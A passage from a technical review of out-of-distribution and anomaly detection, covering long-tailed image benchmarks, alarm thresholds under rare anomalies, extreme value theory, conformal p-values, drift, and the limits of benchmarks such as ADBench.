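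The table gives four of the six results, averaged over six sets of OOD pictures. Much of the research on long-tailed data reverses the usual definition of FPR95 and reports the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. The table gives this rate under a plainer name.

| Detector | AUROC, balanced → long-tailed | False alarms when 95% of OOD inputs are caught | Accuracy on normal classes |
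|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.859 → 0.723 | 53% → 66% | 93% → 72% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.967 → 0.899 | 15% → 35% | 93% → 73% |
| Energy, with borrowed pictures | 0.966 → 0.893 | 15% → 41% | 93% → 75% |
| Extra reject class (NTOM) | 0.969 → 0.929 | 15% → 29% | 91% → 66% |

Outlier exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain about pictures borrowed from other datasets, does much better than the plain softmax score, but its false alarms still more than double when the training data is long-tailed. In a plot of its features, horses and ships, both tail classes, overlapped heavily with OOD pictures, while aeroplanes and cars were well separated from them. Combining outlier exposure with any of three standard corrections for long-tailed data, including logit adjustment, did not raise its AUROC.

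The comparison overstates the effect of imbalance in two ways. CIFAR10-LT has only about 12,400 training pictures, against 50,000 in the balanced set, so part of the loss may come from having less data. The test set is also balanced, so the five rarest classes make up half of the normal test pictures but only about 7% of the training pictures. A user whose future inputs follow the training distribution would get fewer false alarms overall, though a picture from a rare class would be just as likely to cause one.

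Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, measured head and tail classes separately. They compared outlier exposure with their own method, COCL, on CIFAR10-LT and on CIFAR100-LT, whose classes range from 500 pictures down to 5:

| Measure | CIFAR10-LT, outlier exposure | CIFAR10-LT, COCL | CIFAR100-LT, outlier exposure | CIFAR100-LT, COCL |
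|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, tail classes against OOD | 0.826 | 0.919 | 0.641 | 0.749 |
| AUROC, head classes against OOD | 0.960 | 0.963 | 0.844 | 0.877 |
| OOD inputs accepted when 95% of tail pictures pass | 72% | 34% | 92% | 77% |
| OOD inputs accepted when 95% of head pictures pass | 21% | 20% | 70% | 66% |

With outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT, a threshold that keeps 95% of tail pictures also accepts 72% of OOD pictures. Confusion with head classes is a smaller problem there but serious on CIFAR100-LT, where 70% of OOD pictures pass at the threshold for head classes. Miao and colleagues also plotted the average probability that a simpler detector with an outlier class assigned to each normal class when shown OOD pictures. The probability was highest for the head classes, as in the example of the fox.

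### Remedies that borrow pictures

Wang and colleagues' remedy, PASCL, adds a contrastive loss that applies only to tail classes. For each tail picture, training pulls its features towards those of other pictures of the same class and pushes them away from those of other tail classes and borrowed pictures. PASCL leaves out head classes because they are already easy to separate and have so many pictures that they would dominate the loss. It also doesn't pull the borrowed pictures towards one another, since they have little in common. Both restrictions seem to matter, since with house numbers as the OOD data, the two together raised AUROC on CIFAR10-LT from 0.951 to 0.966, but neither helped alone.

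The borrowed pictures for the CIFAR sets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs. For ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, Wang and colleagues used 517,711 pictures from 500 other ImageNet classes. Detection improved slightly, with average AUROC rising from 0.898 to 0.910 on CIFAR10-LT and from 0.663 to 0.680 on ImageNet-LT. On ImageNet-LT, catching 95% of OOD pictures still caused false alarms on 88% of normal ones. Classification improved more, with accuracy on ImageNet-LT rising from 38% to 45%, helped by a second set of output layers tuned only on normal data.

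COCL uses the same kinds of borrowed pictures but assigns them to a separate reject class. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that a reject class did worse than outlier exposure on balanced data, but it does better on long-tailed data. Outlier exposure trains the network to give outliers equal probabilities for all classes, which conflicts with the rest of training, where the network learns to favour head classes. On CIFAR10-LT, replacing this target with a reject class left AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.899. At the threshold that accepts 95% of normal pictures, it cut the share of OOD pictures accepted from 53% to 41%.

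COCL then makes three changes, each aimed at one or both errors:

- For each tail class, the network learns a prototype, a typical feature vector that stands in for the missing examples. Training pulls tail pictures towards their prototype and away from borrowed ones.
- Another loss keeps borrowed pictures closer to one another than to head-class pictures, by at least a set margin.
- At test time, COCL applies logit adjustment to the normal classes but not to the outlier class.

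The last step needs no training. At full strength on CIFAR10-LT, it multiplies the weight of trucks by about 250 and that of aeroplanes by 2.5, relative to the outlier class, so a truck that would otherwise be rejected can be assigned to its own class. This step alone raised AUROC from 0.899 to 0.921 and accuracy on the tail classes from 57% to 77%. All three changes together gave an AUROC of 0.933 and a tail accuracy of 78%. COCL did not help when the OOD pictures resembled the normal ones. With CIFAR100-LT as normal data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, its AUROC was 0.621, slightly below the 0.626 of outlier exposure.

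A single outlier class has to cover images as different as teapots and clouds, so *EAT* (Wei, Wang and Zhang, 2023) uses several, with 3 for CIFAR10-LT and 30 for the two larger sets. At each step, the method assigns each unlabelled borrowed picture to the outlier class the network currently rates most probable, then trains the network to predict that class. The novelty score is the total probability of the outlier classes. When Wei and colleagues removed these classes, AUROC for house numbers against CIFAR10-LT fell from 0.979 to 0.849.

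EAT also cuts objects out of tail pictures and pastes them onto borrowed pictures or head-class pictures. If all 50 trucks stand on roads, a network may learn to recognise the road instead of the truck. Pasting the trucks onto pictures of forests and kitchens as well forces it to rely on the truck. EAT needs 300,000 borrowed pictures for the CIFAR sets. Its average AUROC was 0.929 on CIFAR10-LT and 0.755 on CIFAR100-LT.

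More accurate networks tend to be better detectors on balanced data, so Wei and colleagues also tested whether a good long-tailed classifier is enough for detection by itself. GLMC, a classifier designed for long-tailed data, had an accuracy of 54.5% on CIFAR100-LT but an AUROC of only 0.650. Adding EAT raised its AUROC to 0.731 and lowered its accuracy to 52.3%.

### Choosing outliers and using pretrained features

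The methods above pick borrowed pictures at random. In *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025) sort them by whether the network tends to confuse them with head classes, with tail classes or with neither in particular. Training uses a mixture of all three groups for the first three-quarters of the time and only the neutral group after that. Their method, RSCL, also changes how strongly the contrastive losses act on each class as training goes on. On CIFAR100-LT, either change alone raised AUROC from 0.742 to about 0.752, and both together raised it to 0.761.

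More surprisingly, when they reran older methods on ImageNet-LT, three from 2021 or earlier that were not designed for long tails had AUROCs of about 0.76. The specialised methods PASCL, EAT and COCL had lower AUROCs of 0.686, 0.696 and 0.721, while RSCL reached 0.789. The older methods classified normal pictures less accurately, at 36% to 40%, compared with 43% to 45% for PASCL, EAT and COCL. One of the older methods, energy with borrowed pictures, had an AUROC of 0.648 in Wang and colleagues' experiments. This eleven-point difference for the same method suggests that the training set-up matters at least as much as the remedies do.

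Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (November 2025) reported much larger gains in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their method takes features from a pretrained network, after adjusting the network's internal averages and variances to the new data. It then links each picture to those with the most similar features, and a second network refines the features by combining those of linked pictures. The features of a rare truck picture can thus be improved using the few other truck pictures. The method trains on the same borrowed collections as PASCL and COCL.

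AUROC rose to 0.974 on CIFAR10-LT and 0.851 on CIFAR100-LT, and accuracy on the tail classes reached 89% and 51%, respectively. Adding the links helped only when the first network was pretrained. In that case, the links raised AUROC on CIFAR10-LT from 0.914 to 0.963, and the adjustment raised it further to 0.974. When the first network was trained on CIFAR10-LT alone, adding the links lowered AUROC from 0.898 to 0.843.

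These gains should be read with caution, because a network pretrained on ImageNet has already seen many trucks and horses, so the tail classes are rare only in the second stage of training. For ImageNet-LT, the pretrained network was DINO. Its standard version was trained on ImageNet without labels, so it has probably seen the pictures that ImageNet-LT leaves out. Even so, AUROC on ImageNet-LT was only 0.748. The links at test time also connect test pictures with one another, so a user whose inputs arrive one at a time would have to collect a batch first.

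### Remedies without borrowed pictures

Hospitals and factories may have no suitable outside pictures to use as outliers, so *VMF-GOS* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) creates artificial ones from the features of the normal data. The method scales every feature vector to length 1 and describes each class by an average direction μ and a concentration κ, which is higher when the class's vectors lie closer to μ. If t is the cosine of the angle between a picture's feature vector and its class's μ, then 2κ(1 − t) roughly follows a chi-square distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom, where d is the number of features.

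With d = 129 and κ = 1,000, this quantity has a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 16, so a typical picture has t = 0.936. The method places outliers two to three standard deviations above the mean, where t lies between 0.912 and 0.920, to form a ring just outside the class. Every class, whether head or tail, gets the same number of outliers. However, the ring is only as accurate as the estimates of μ and κ, which come from five pictures for the smallest classes of CIFAR100-LT.

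The method had an average AUROC of 0.917 on CIFAR10-LT, below EAT's 0.929, and 0.771 on CIFAR100-LT, above EAT's 0.755. On CIFAR100-LT, the gap between the two methods varied widely with the type of image. The method scored 0.984 on house numbers, compared with EAT's 0.831, but only 0.711 on textures, compared with 0.803, and 0.679 on photographs of scenes, compared with 0.783.

Some detection errors on long-tailed data come from the score rather than the network. In *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, Peng, Chen and Gu (2026) trained an ordinary classifier with logit adjustment and no auxiliary data. Scoring images by Mahalanobis distance, with a separate covariance matrix for each class, gave an AUROC of 0.465 on CIFAR10-LT, which is worse than chance. One cause was that tail classes have far too few images to estimate their own covariance matrices. The other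 was that feature vectors tended to be longer for rare classes, by 13% to 49% in the examples they plotted, so the distance partly measured how common a class was.

Their repair scales all feature vectors to length 1. Each class keeps its own mean, but all classes share one covariance matrix, estimated from the deviations around those means. A small constant added to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible. The AUROC rose to 0.857 on CIFAR10-LT and from 0.504 to 0.784 on CIFAR100-LT. On CIFAR10-LT, scaling mattered more than sharing the matrix. Scaling without sharing gave 0.777, while sharing without scaling gave 0.454.

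The comparison with raw Mahalanobis distance overstates the repair's benefit, because the same classifier's energy score already reached 0.851 on CIFAR10-LT. On CIFAR100-LT, the repaired distance was clearly better than the energy score, which reached 0.734. On a long-tailed set of 100 ImageNet classes, with other ImageNet classes as OOD data, the repair raised the simple classifier's AUROC only from 0.529 to 0.635. With features from a PASCL-trained network, it raised AUROC from 0.432 to 0.883, so the extra training needed to get better features can still be worthwhile.

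The published averages for the main methods are below. The studies trained their networks in different ways, so small differences mean little.

| Method | AUROC, CIFAR10-LT | AUROC, CIFAR100-LT | AUROC, ImageNet-LT | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.898 | 0.729 | 0.663 | Borrowed pictures |
| PASCL | 0.910 | 0.733 | 0.680 | Borrowed pictures |
| COCL | 0.933 | 0.783 | 0.719 | Borrowed pictures |
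| EAT | 0.929 | 0.755 | 0.698 | Borrowed pictures |
| RSCL | 0.935 | 0.761 | 0.789 | Selected borrowed pictures |
| Linked pictures | 0.974 | 0.851 | 0.748 | Borrowed pictures and a pretrained network |
| VMF-GOS | 0.917 | 0.771 | not tested | None |

### Driverless cars and the heavy tail

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that this is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requested confirmation at once that a queue built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then updated its software to give the cars information about power cuts in the area.

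Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals, a rare class, and the request for confirmation worked like an alarm on a tail input. A single alarm is easy to handle. But the Good–Turing estimate assumes that events are independent, and these were not, because one power cut produced thousands of them in a day.

Other events are missing from the plans. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that developers cannot remove every such event by test-driving and fixing each problem that appears. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every 100,000 miles, and all kinds of surprise are equally common. If there are only ten kinds, each has a 95% chance of appearing within 3 million miles, and fixing those that appear leaves about one surprise every 2 million miles. If there are 100,000 kinds, the same drive produces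 about 30 surprises, almost certainly all different, and fixing them lowers the rate by only 0.03%.

Koopman concludes that a car also has to recognise surprises and stay safe during them. The argument is weaker if one fix covers many kinds of surprise, as a rule to brake for any large object in the road would. A company can check this with its log of surprises. If nearly all the entries recorded after a fix are still of kinds seen only once, the missing mass is still large and the fixes are not generalising.

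## Setting the alarm threshold when anomalies are rare

Even a detector that ranks inputs almost perfectly can raise mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is an anomaly, and a detector catches 99% of anomalies with a false alarm rate of 1%. In a million inputs, it catches 99 of the 100 anomalies but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal inputs, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

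If π is the base rate, d the share of anomalies caught and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Half of the alarms are real when true and false alarms are equally common. If the detection rate d stays at 0.99, the false-alarm rate f has to fall to about 1 in 10,100. But raising the threshold to reduce f also lowers d. If normal and anomalous scores follow two Gaussians with the same spread, this detector has an AUROC of 0.9995, but it catches only 81% of anomalies at the threshold where half of its alarms are real.

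### The base-rate argument in intrusion detection

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied this arithmetic to a small computer network with a couple of dozen users. The network logs a million records a day and suffers about two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If the detector examines ten records at a time, it judges 100,000 events a day, and two of them are intrusions.

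| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Real alarms, if it catches every intrusion | Real alarms, if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |

When intrusions are rare, the false alarm rate matters far more than the share of intrusions caught. A security officer could investigate a handful of alarms a day, but Axelsson expected the officer to start ignoring them if most were false. Axelsson based this on studies of operators in power stations and factories, because nobody had run such experiments in computer security. Hugueny, Clifton and Tarassenko report in *Probabilistic patient monitoring using extreme value theory* that bedside monitors in hospitals raise so many false alarms that staff typically ignore them.

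Axelsson then compared published test results with the required false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. Several detectors had rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. A few came close, including one that matched signatures of known attacks, but signature detectors caught far fewer new kinds of attack.

Axelsson's own paper contains some of the best replies to the argument. The base rate was a guess, and so was the choice of ten records as the unit to judge. Someone using a stolen password may leave traces in far more than ten records. Suppose a detector judges each user's whole day instead, and intruders are using 2 of 24 accounts. If it catches 70% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%, about 86% of its alarms are real. The drawback is that the alarm comes later, which gives the intruder the rest of the day to do damage.

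Another option is to change how operators respond to alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Bayes' rule shows why waiting for more evidence can help. In the opening example, the odds of an anomaly start at 1 to 9,999, and each alarm multiplies them by 0.99/0.01, or 99. One alarm raises the probability to 1%, a second independent alarm about the same source raises it to about 50%, and a third to 99%. These figures assume that the alarms are independent, which is not the case when, for example, an accountant who works at night for a good reason sets off the same alarm every night.

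### Quantiles of normal scores

We can estimate only the false alarm rate, f, from normal data, so the simplest method is to choose a tolerable f and use the scores of normal inputs to set the threshold. With 1,000 scores and a target of 1%, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score.

The engineer should set the threshold using held-out inputs, as with ν. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Support Vector Machines*, trained a one-class support vector machine on 160 normal examples and found that some of the 40 held-out normal examples scored much higher than the training examples.

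Setting a conventional detector's threshold at the highest held-out score is unreliable when there are few held-out examples. A test on an industrial burner had only eight held-out windows. One of them had an unusually high score on the gas-pressure sensor, which raised the threshold and delayed detection of a deliberate fault from window 42 to window 47. With eight held-out scores, the expected false alarm rate is also 1 in 9, because a new normal score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all nine.

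Their own method surrounds the normal data with artificial anomalies, uses these to convert scores into probabilities, and raises an alarm when the probability of an anomaly exceeds 0.5. It detected the fault on that sensor at window 43. But it assumes that normal inputs and anomalies are equally common. If only 1 input in 10,000 is an anomaly, Bayes' rule lowers a probability of 0.5 to about 0.0001.

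### Extreme value theory

Setting a threshold for a very low false alarm rate requires an estimate of the far tail of the scores of normal data, where there are few examples or none. Extreme value theory can be used to extrapolate into this tail. Suppose the pump's sensor takes a reading every minute, and healthy readings are independent and Gaussian. A threshold of three standard deviations from the mean gives about four false alarms a day. The engineer would have to raise it to about 4.5 standard deviations for the most extreme of a day's 1,440 healthy readings to cross it on only one day in a hundred.

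That calculation relies on knowing the distribution. The Fisher–Tippett theorem covers cases where the engineer does not know it. If the largest of m independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution as m grows, that distribution must have the form

H(y) = exp[−(1 + ξy)^(−1/ξ)],

where y is the rescaled maximum. The shape parameter ξ determines which of three families it belongs to:

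- Gumbel (ξ = 0, where the formula becomes exp(−e^(−y))) applies to tails that shrink about exponentially or faster, such as a Gaussian's.
- Fréchet (ξ > 0) applies to heavy tails, in which very large values are much more common.
- Weibull (ξ < 0) applies to distributions with a hard upper limit, such as a uniform one.

A related result describes all scores above a high cut-off u, so the engineer can use more data than the maximum alone. For most distributions, the chance that a score above u exceeds it by more than y approaches the generalised Pareto form (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ), where β sets the scale.

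Suppose 50 of 1,000 held-out healthy scores exceed u = 5, by 0.8 on average. With ξ = 0, the false alarm rate at a threshold of 5 + y is 0.05e^(−y/0.8), which falls to 1 in 10,100 at a threshold of 10.0. With ξ = 0.2 and the same average excess, the same rate requires a threshold of 12.9. An engineer who wrongly assumed ξ = 0 and set the threshold at 10.0 would get a false alarm about once in 2,200 readings. It is hard to tell the two shapes apart from only 50 scores. Lowering u supplies more scores, but the formula then fits them less well.

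Extreme value methods traditionally look for unusually large or small values, which fails when normal data have several peaks. For the two-speed pump, a faulty reading of 4 lies in the middle of the range. *Extending the Generalised Pareto Distribution for Novelty Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, 2013) applies the theory to the density f(x) instead of x. The method computes the density of each normal input under the model of normality, then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the lowest densities. A reading of 4 now counts as extreme because its density is low. The method also reduces any number of features to one number, so it can flag a slightly raised breathing rate together with slightly low blood oxygen, a combination that often means a patient's breathing is failing.

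The test used a hospital model made of 400 Gaussians and trained on four vital signs from 150 stable patients. The test data came from 332 high-risk patients in another hospital and included about 16,000 hours from patients who stayed stable and 43 hours that clinicians judged abnormal. The existing alarm threshold lay at the model's 98.5th percentile, so 1.5% of readings from a patient who followed the model exactly would exceed it. With a reading every 20 seconds, an alarm for each of these would mean about 65 alarms a day.

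The extreme readings of real stable patients had a clearly different distribution from those the model predicted, so extrapolating from the model would have put the threshold in the wrong place. A Pareto distribution fitted to the patients' own extreme readings matched most of them well, and abnormal patients' readings followed a different pattern. This suggests that a second threshold, further out, could remove some false alarms. However, the fit was poor at the very end of the tail, where a threshold for a very low false alarm rate would lie.

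### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods avoid any assumption about the shape of the tail. The engineer sets aside n normal examples for calibration, trains the detector on the rest and compares each new score with the calibration scores. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, define the p-value of a new input as

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).

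The method assumes that the calibration examples and a new normal input are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. Raising an alarm whenever p ≤ α therefore gives a false alarm rate of at most α, whichever detector produced the scores, though a bad detector will catch few anomalies.

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when the new score is higher than all n calibration scores. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,100 therefore requires about 10,100 calibration examples. With only 1,000, the p-value never falls below 1/1,001, so a detector set to that rate would never raise an alarm. The limit is severe for factories that start with a few pictures of a new product, a case that *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) considers. With eight pictures, the smallest possible p-value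 is 1/9.

Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data by using every example for both training and calibration in turn, but its guarantees are weaker. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software can also replace the ranks with a smooth density estimate, which allows arbitrarily small p-values. This loses the guarantee because, like extreme value theory, it extrapolates into a tail that the data do not cover.

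The guarantee is also an average over all possible calibration sets. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out that this is of little help to someone with a single "unlucky" set. If the threshold is the highest of 10,099 calibration scores, the chance that the true false alarm rate is more than double the target is about 14%. To be 95% sure of staying within the target, the engineer would need about 30,000 examples. Bates and colleagues construct p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, though using them sometimes means catching fewer anomalies.

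For a batch of inputs, an engineer may prefer to limit the share of alarms that are false, which is 1 minus precision. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the inputs with the k lowest p-values. With 1,000 inputs and α = 10%, a lone anomaly needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less, which requires at least 9,999 calibration examples. Ten anomalies are all flagged if each has a p-value of 0.001 or less, which requires only 999. The procedure is therefore stricter when anomalies are rarer, and the engineer doesn't need to know the base rate.

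Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated an isolation forest with 1,000 calibration examples and a 20% limit on the share of alarms that are false. In the demonstration, 18% of alarms were false and the detector caught 99% of anomalies. The share in any one batch can exceed the limit, which holds only on average over repeated datasets, as *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) stresses.

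Fisher's method can raise too many false alarms when it combines conformal p-values. It adds up the logarithms of the p-values to test whether a batch contains any anomalies, and it assumes that the p-values are independent. Conformal p-values are dependent because they share a calibration set, and an unusual set shifts them all together. Bates and colleagues calculate that with large samples and three times as many test inputs as calibration examples, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate has a 20.5% rate.

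### Time, dependence and drift

Successive readings from a machine or a patient resemble each other, so an engineer can learn little from ten thousand readings taken in a single morning about how the pump behaves on a cold night. False alarms also tend to come in bursts, because whatever pushed one healthy reading over the threshold is still present at the next.

Clifton and colleagues measured this dependence in the vital signs by counting records, which are readings with a lower density than any before them. Stable patients' data had produced 20 records by the point where independent data would have produced about 12. The Pareto distribution still described most of the extreme readings, but a good fit to all the readings together is not enough to predict how the alarms will cluster in one patient.

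Even a small false alarm rate produces frequent false alarms when a detector tests readings continuously. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses a conformal threshold of 1 in 1,000, which gives a false alarm about every three hours if readings arrive every ten seconds. A threshold of 1 in 10,100 would give one every 28 hours for a single machine, or every 17 minutes across a hundred machines. Limiting false alarms to one a month requires a threshold of about 1 in 259,000 and about that many calibration readings, which take a month to collect from one machine.

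Over a month, though, normal behaviour may change. Suppose warm weather raises the pump's average vibration from 2 to 2.5 without harming it. With the threshold still at three standard deviations from the old average, the false alarm rate rises from 0.27% to 2.3%. More calibration data from before the change would not help.

*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) shows this in a search for new particles. The calibration events came from a neighbouring range of measurements with a slightly different background. The false alarm rate was about 8.7% instead of the intended 5%, and making the calibration set a thousand times larger did not lower it. Giving more weight to the calibration events that best matched the test region reduced the rate to 5%, but this reweighting requires some data from the new conditions.

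### Thresholds that adapt

Adaptive methods recalibrate as the data arrive. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, take a pretrained forecasting model and use its error as the novelty score. Each past error i gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the p-value becomes

p = (1 + total weight of past errors at least as large as the new one) / (1 + total weight of all past errors).

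The method keeps adjusting the weights so that recent p-values are spread as evenly as possible between 0 and 1, as they should be for normal data. On a signal with a daily cycle, it can learn to give more weight to errors from the same part of the cycle. The false alarm rate is then at most α plus a term that grows with the difference between the weighted past data and the present data. The engineer cannot compute this term without knowing how much the data have drifted.

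The lowest possible p-value is now 1/(1 + total weight), so adapting quickly makes it harder to keep false alarms rare. In a simpler scheme, each past error counts 1% less with every new reading. The total weight then levels off at about 100, so p cannot fall below about 1 in 101. To reach 1 in 10,100, the weights must fade a hundred times more slowly, and the detector then takes a hundred times as long to adjust to a change.

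Slow faults are a greater danger. Suppose a worn bearing raises the pump's average vibration by 0.01 a day. The average would pass a fixed threshold of 3.5 after 150 days. But if a detector compares each reading with the average of the previous 30 days, the difference is only about 0.16, or a third of a standard deviation. It is still that small after 600 days, when vibration has reached 8.

Martinez Gil and colleagues assume that the past errors are "ideally" free of anomalies, but a slow fault breaks this assumption without raising an alarm. Axelsson warned that an attacker could do the same deliberately, by gradually teaching a self-learning detector to accept illegitimate activity as normal.

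One precaution is to retrain only on data that the detector has judged normal. Clifton and colleagues, in their work on support vector machines, describe updating an aircraft engine's model after each flight that looks normal under the existing model. This keeps sudden faults out of the training data, but each small step of a slow fault still passes. They also suggest checking a new machine's first readings against a model built from many machines of the same type. Repeating that check throughout the machine's life would provide a reference that the fault cannot shift. This fixed model can have a looser threshold, since it only has to detect changes that have become large.

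### Alarms that come too early

For a moving robot, the timing of an alarm matters as much as its accuracy. *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot arm that carries an object on a flat plate at full speed and sometimes drops it. The researchers replayed each failed run with an emergency stop at different moments to find the last one when stopping would still have saved the object. An alarm after that moment is too late to prevent the drop, and one long before it interrupts a run that might have succeeded.

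They used the data to test Fail-Detect, which learns from successful runs and raises an alarm when an out-of-distribution (OOD) score leaves a conformal band that varies over the course of the motion. The simulated tests covered several scores, including distance to clusters and the output of a flow model. Every version listed caught all the failures, but only 37% to 39% of its alarms were correct. Each version's accuracy equalled its precision, which, with no missed failures, is possible only if it flagged every successful run as well. On average, the alarms came 8% to 27% of the way through the motion. On a real robot, about half of the alarms were correct, and the detector again flagged every run.

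More than a third of the runs failed, so rarity cannot explain these false alarms. The band's guarantee evidently did not hold for these fast motions. A newer system, FIPER, raises an alarm only when two scores both exceed their conformal thresholds within a short window. Shangguan and colleagues instead train a network on labelled failures to estimate, from the object's movement relative to the plate, the risk that it will drop. The network can learn which unusual movements end in a drop, but it can predict only the kind of failure it was trained on.

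## What benchmark results show and how they mislead

Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are public test sets with labelled anomalies. A detector's score depends partly on how the test set was made, and every way of making one leaves something out.

### How researchers make test sets

The easiest way to build a benchmark is to take a labelled dataset, declare one class normal and treat the others as anomalies, as in the original tests of Deep SVDD. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) did this with image and text datasets, reducing the other classes to 5% of the inputs. The labels are reliable, and the anomalies differ from the normal data in meaning. But the anomalies are ordinary examples of a few known classes, so the test contains no broken sensors or damaged objects. Borrowed anomalies can also make the test much easier. Hayashi and colleagues cite experiments in which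 even a few were enough for a high AUROC, so a high score is weak evidence that a detector can learn from one class.

Another way to build a benchmark is to treat one dataset as normal and a different one as anomalous, such as CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers. This takes almost no work, but two datasets usually differ in many ways besides their subject, including cropping, sharpness and file compression. A detector can use any of these differences to separate them without recognising the objects in the images.

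Testing on real defects and faults avoids this problem. The results are the best evidence of how a detector handles those particular faults, but real examples are expensive to collect and leave out faults that nobody has seen yet.

Finally, researchers can inject anomalies by altering normal data, which lets them choose the type and severity. But the injected anomalies may closely resemble normal data. Han and colleagues draw one type from a Gaussian mixture fitted to the normal data, with its covariance multiplied by 5. For the one-speed pump, this would raise the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1.12, and 62% of the "anomalies" would fall within the range that holds 95% of healthy readings. No detector could achieve an AUROC above 0.73 on them. Injected anomalies can also be unrealistic. In *Normality Constraint Learning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained on poor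 injected anomalies may learn artificial deviations that do not carry over to real data. Results on a test built from such anomalies may not carry over either.

### Tables of numbers

ADBench, published in 2022, was for some years the standard comparison for tabular data. It covered 30 algorithms and 57 datasets in 98,436 experiments. None of the 14 algorithms that used no labels was significantly better than the others in that group. Deep SVDD and DAGMM, the only two in the group with neural networks, did worse than simpler methods. Han and colleagues suggest that deep detectors are harder to tune without labels. All the algorithms ran with default settings, which may have put the deep ones at a disadvantage.

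The differences were much clearer when Han and colleagues injected one type of anomaly at a time:

| Type | How they made it | Best detector without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Multiply the covariance of the normal clusters by 5 | Local outlier factor |
| Global | Draw each feature evenly from a range slightly wider than its normal one | Nearest neighbours |
| Dependency | Remove the relationships between features | Nearest neighbours |
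| Clustered | Multiply the means of the normal clusters by 5 | One-class support vector machine |

The local outlier factor did poorly on clustered anomalies, which can make one another look normal. For every other type of anomaly, the best unsupervised detector beat most of the detectors trained with labelled anomalies. On local anomalies, only one detector trained with labels beat the local outlier factor, and only when more than half of the anomalies in its training data were labelled. Knowing what kind of anomaly to expect can therefore help more than having labelled examples of it.

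On the original datasets, labels helped a lot. With labels for 1% of the anomalies, the median AUROC was 0.756 for algorithms that combine labelled and unlabelled data and 0.608 for ordinary classifiers. But Han and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the same kinds of anomaly could appear in both training and test data. The result does not show how well these algorithms detect new kinds. The random split also left unlabelled anomalies in the training data, so ADBench partly tests resistance to contamination. When Han and colleagues copied each anomaly up to six times, the AUROC of detectors trained without labels fell by a median of 16%.

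A later comparison, *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (2023), found that nearest neighbours did best on datasets with local anomalies and the extended isolation forest did best on those with global ones. The ranking depends on the type of anomaly in both comparisons, but the results differ on which detector suits which type, possibly because ADBench used injected anomalies for this test.

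Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, used a deliberately simple rule to test the ADBench benchmark. The rule scores an input's novelty as the share of its features that fall in the lowest or highest 5% of the training values. Trained on normal data alone, it ranked second of five detectors, behind a diffusion method and slightly ahead of Deep SVDD, the one-class support vector machine and GOAD. Its performance did not differ significantly from that of any of the other four.

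The rule misses anomalies whose features are each ordinary on their own. If normal inputs form a ring of radius 1, the empty centre at (0, 0) scores 0, while the normal input (1, 0) scores 0.5. A detector that makes this mistake can rank so high only if many of the benchmark's anomalies are extreme in single features, or if averaging over dozens of datasets hides the failures. Röchner and colleagues emphasise the averaging, and propose grouping applications into "scenarios" that share a type of anomaly, a type of data, a time limit and so on, and ranking detectors separately within each one.

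They also discuss the objections that separate rankings could split the field into niches and that, with enough rankings, every new method could come first in at least one. They answer that the application should determine the measure, and that the present rankings allow broad but shallow comparisons. Their case is convincing for users, who have one application and little interest in an average over 57 datasets.

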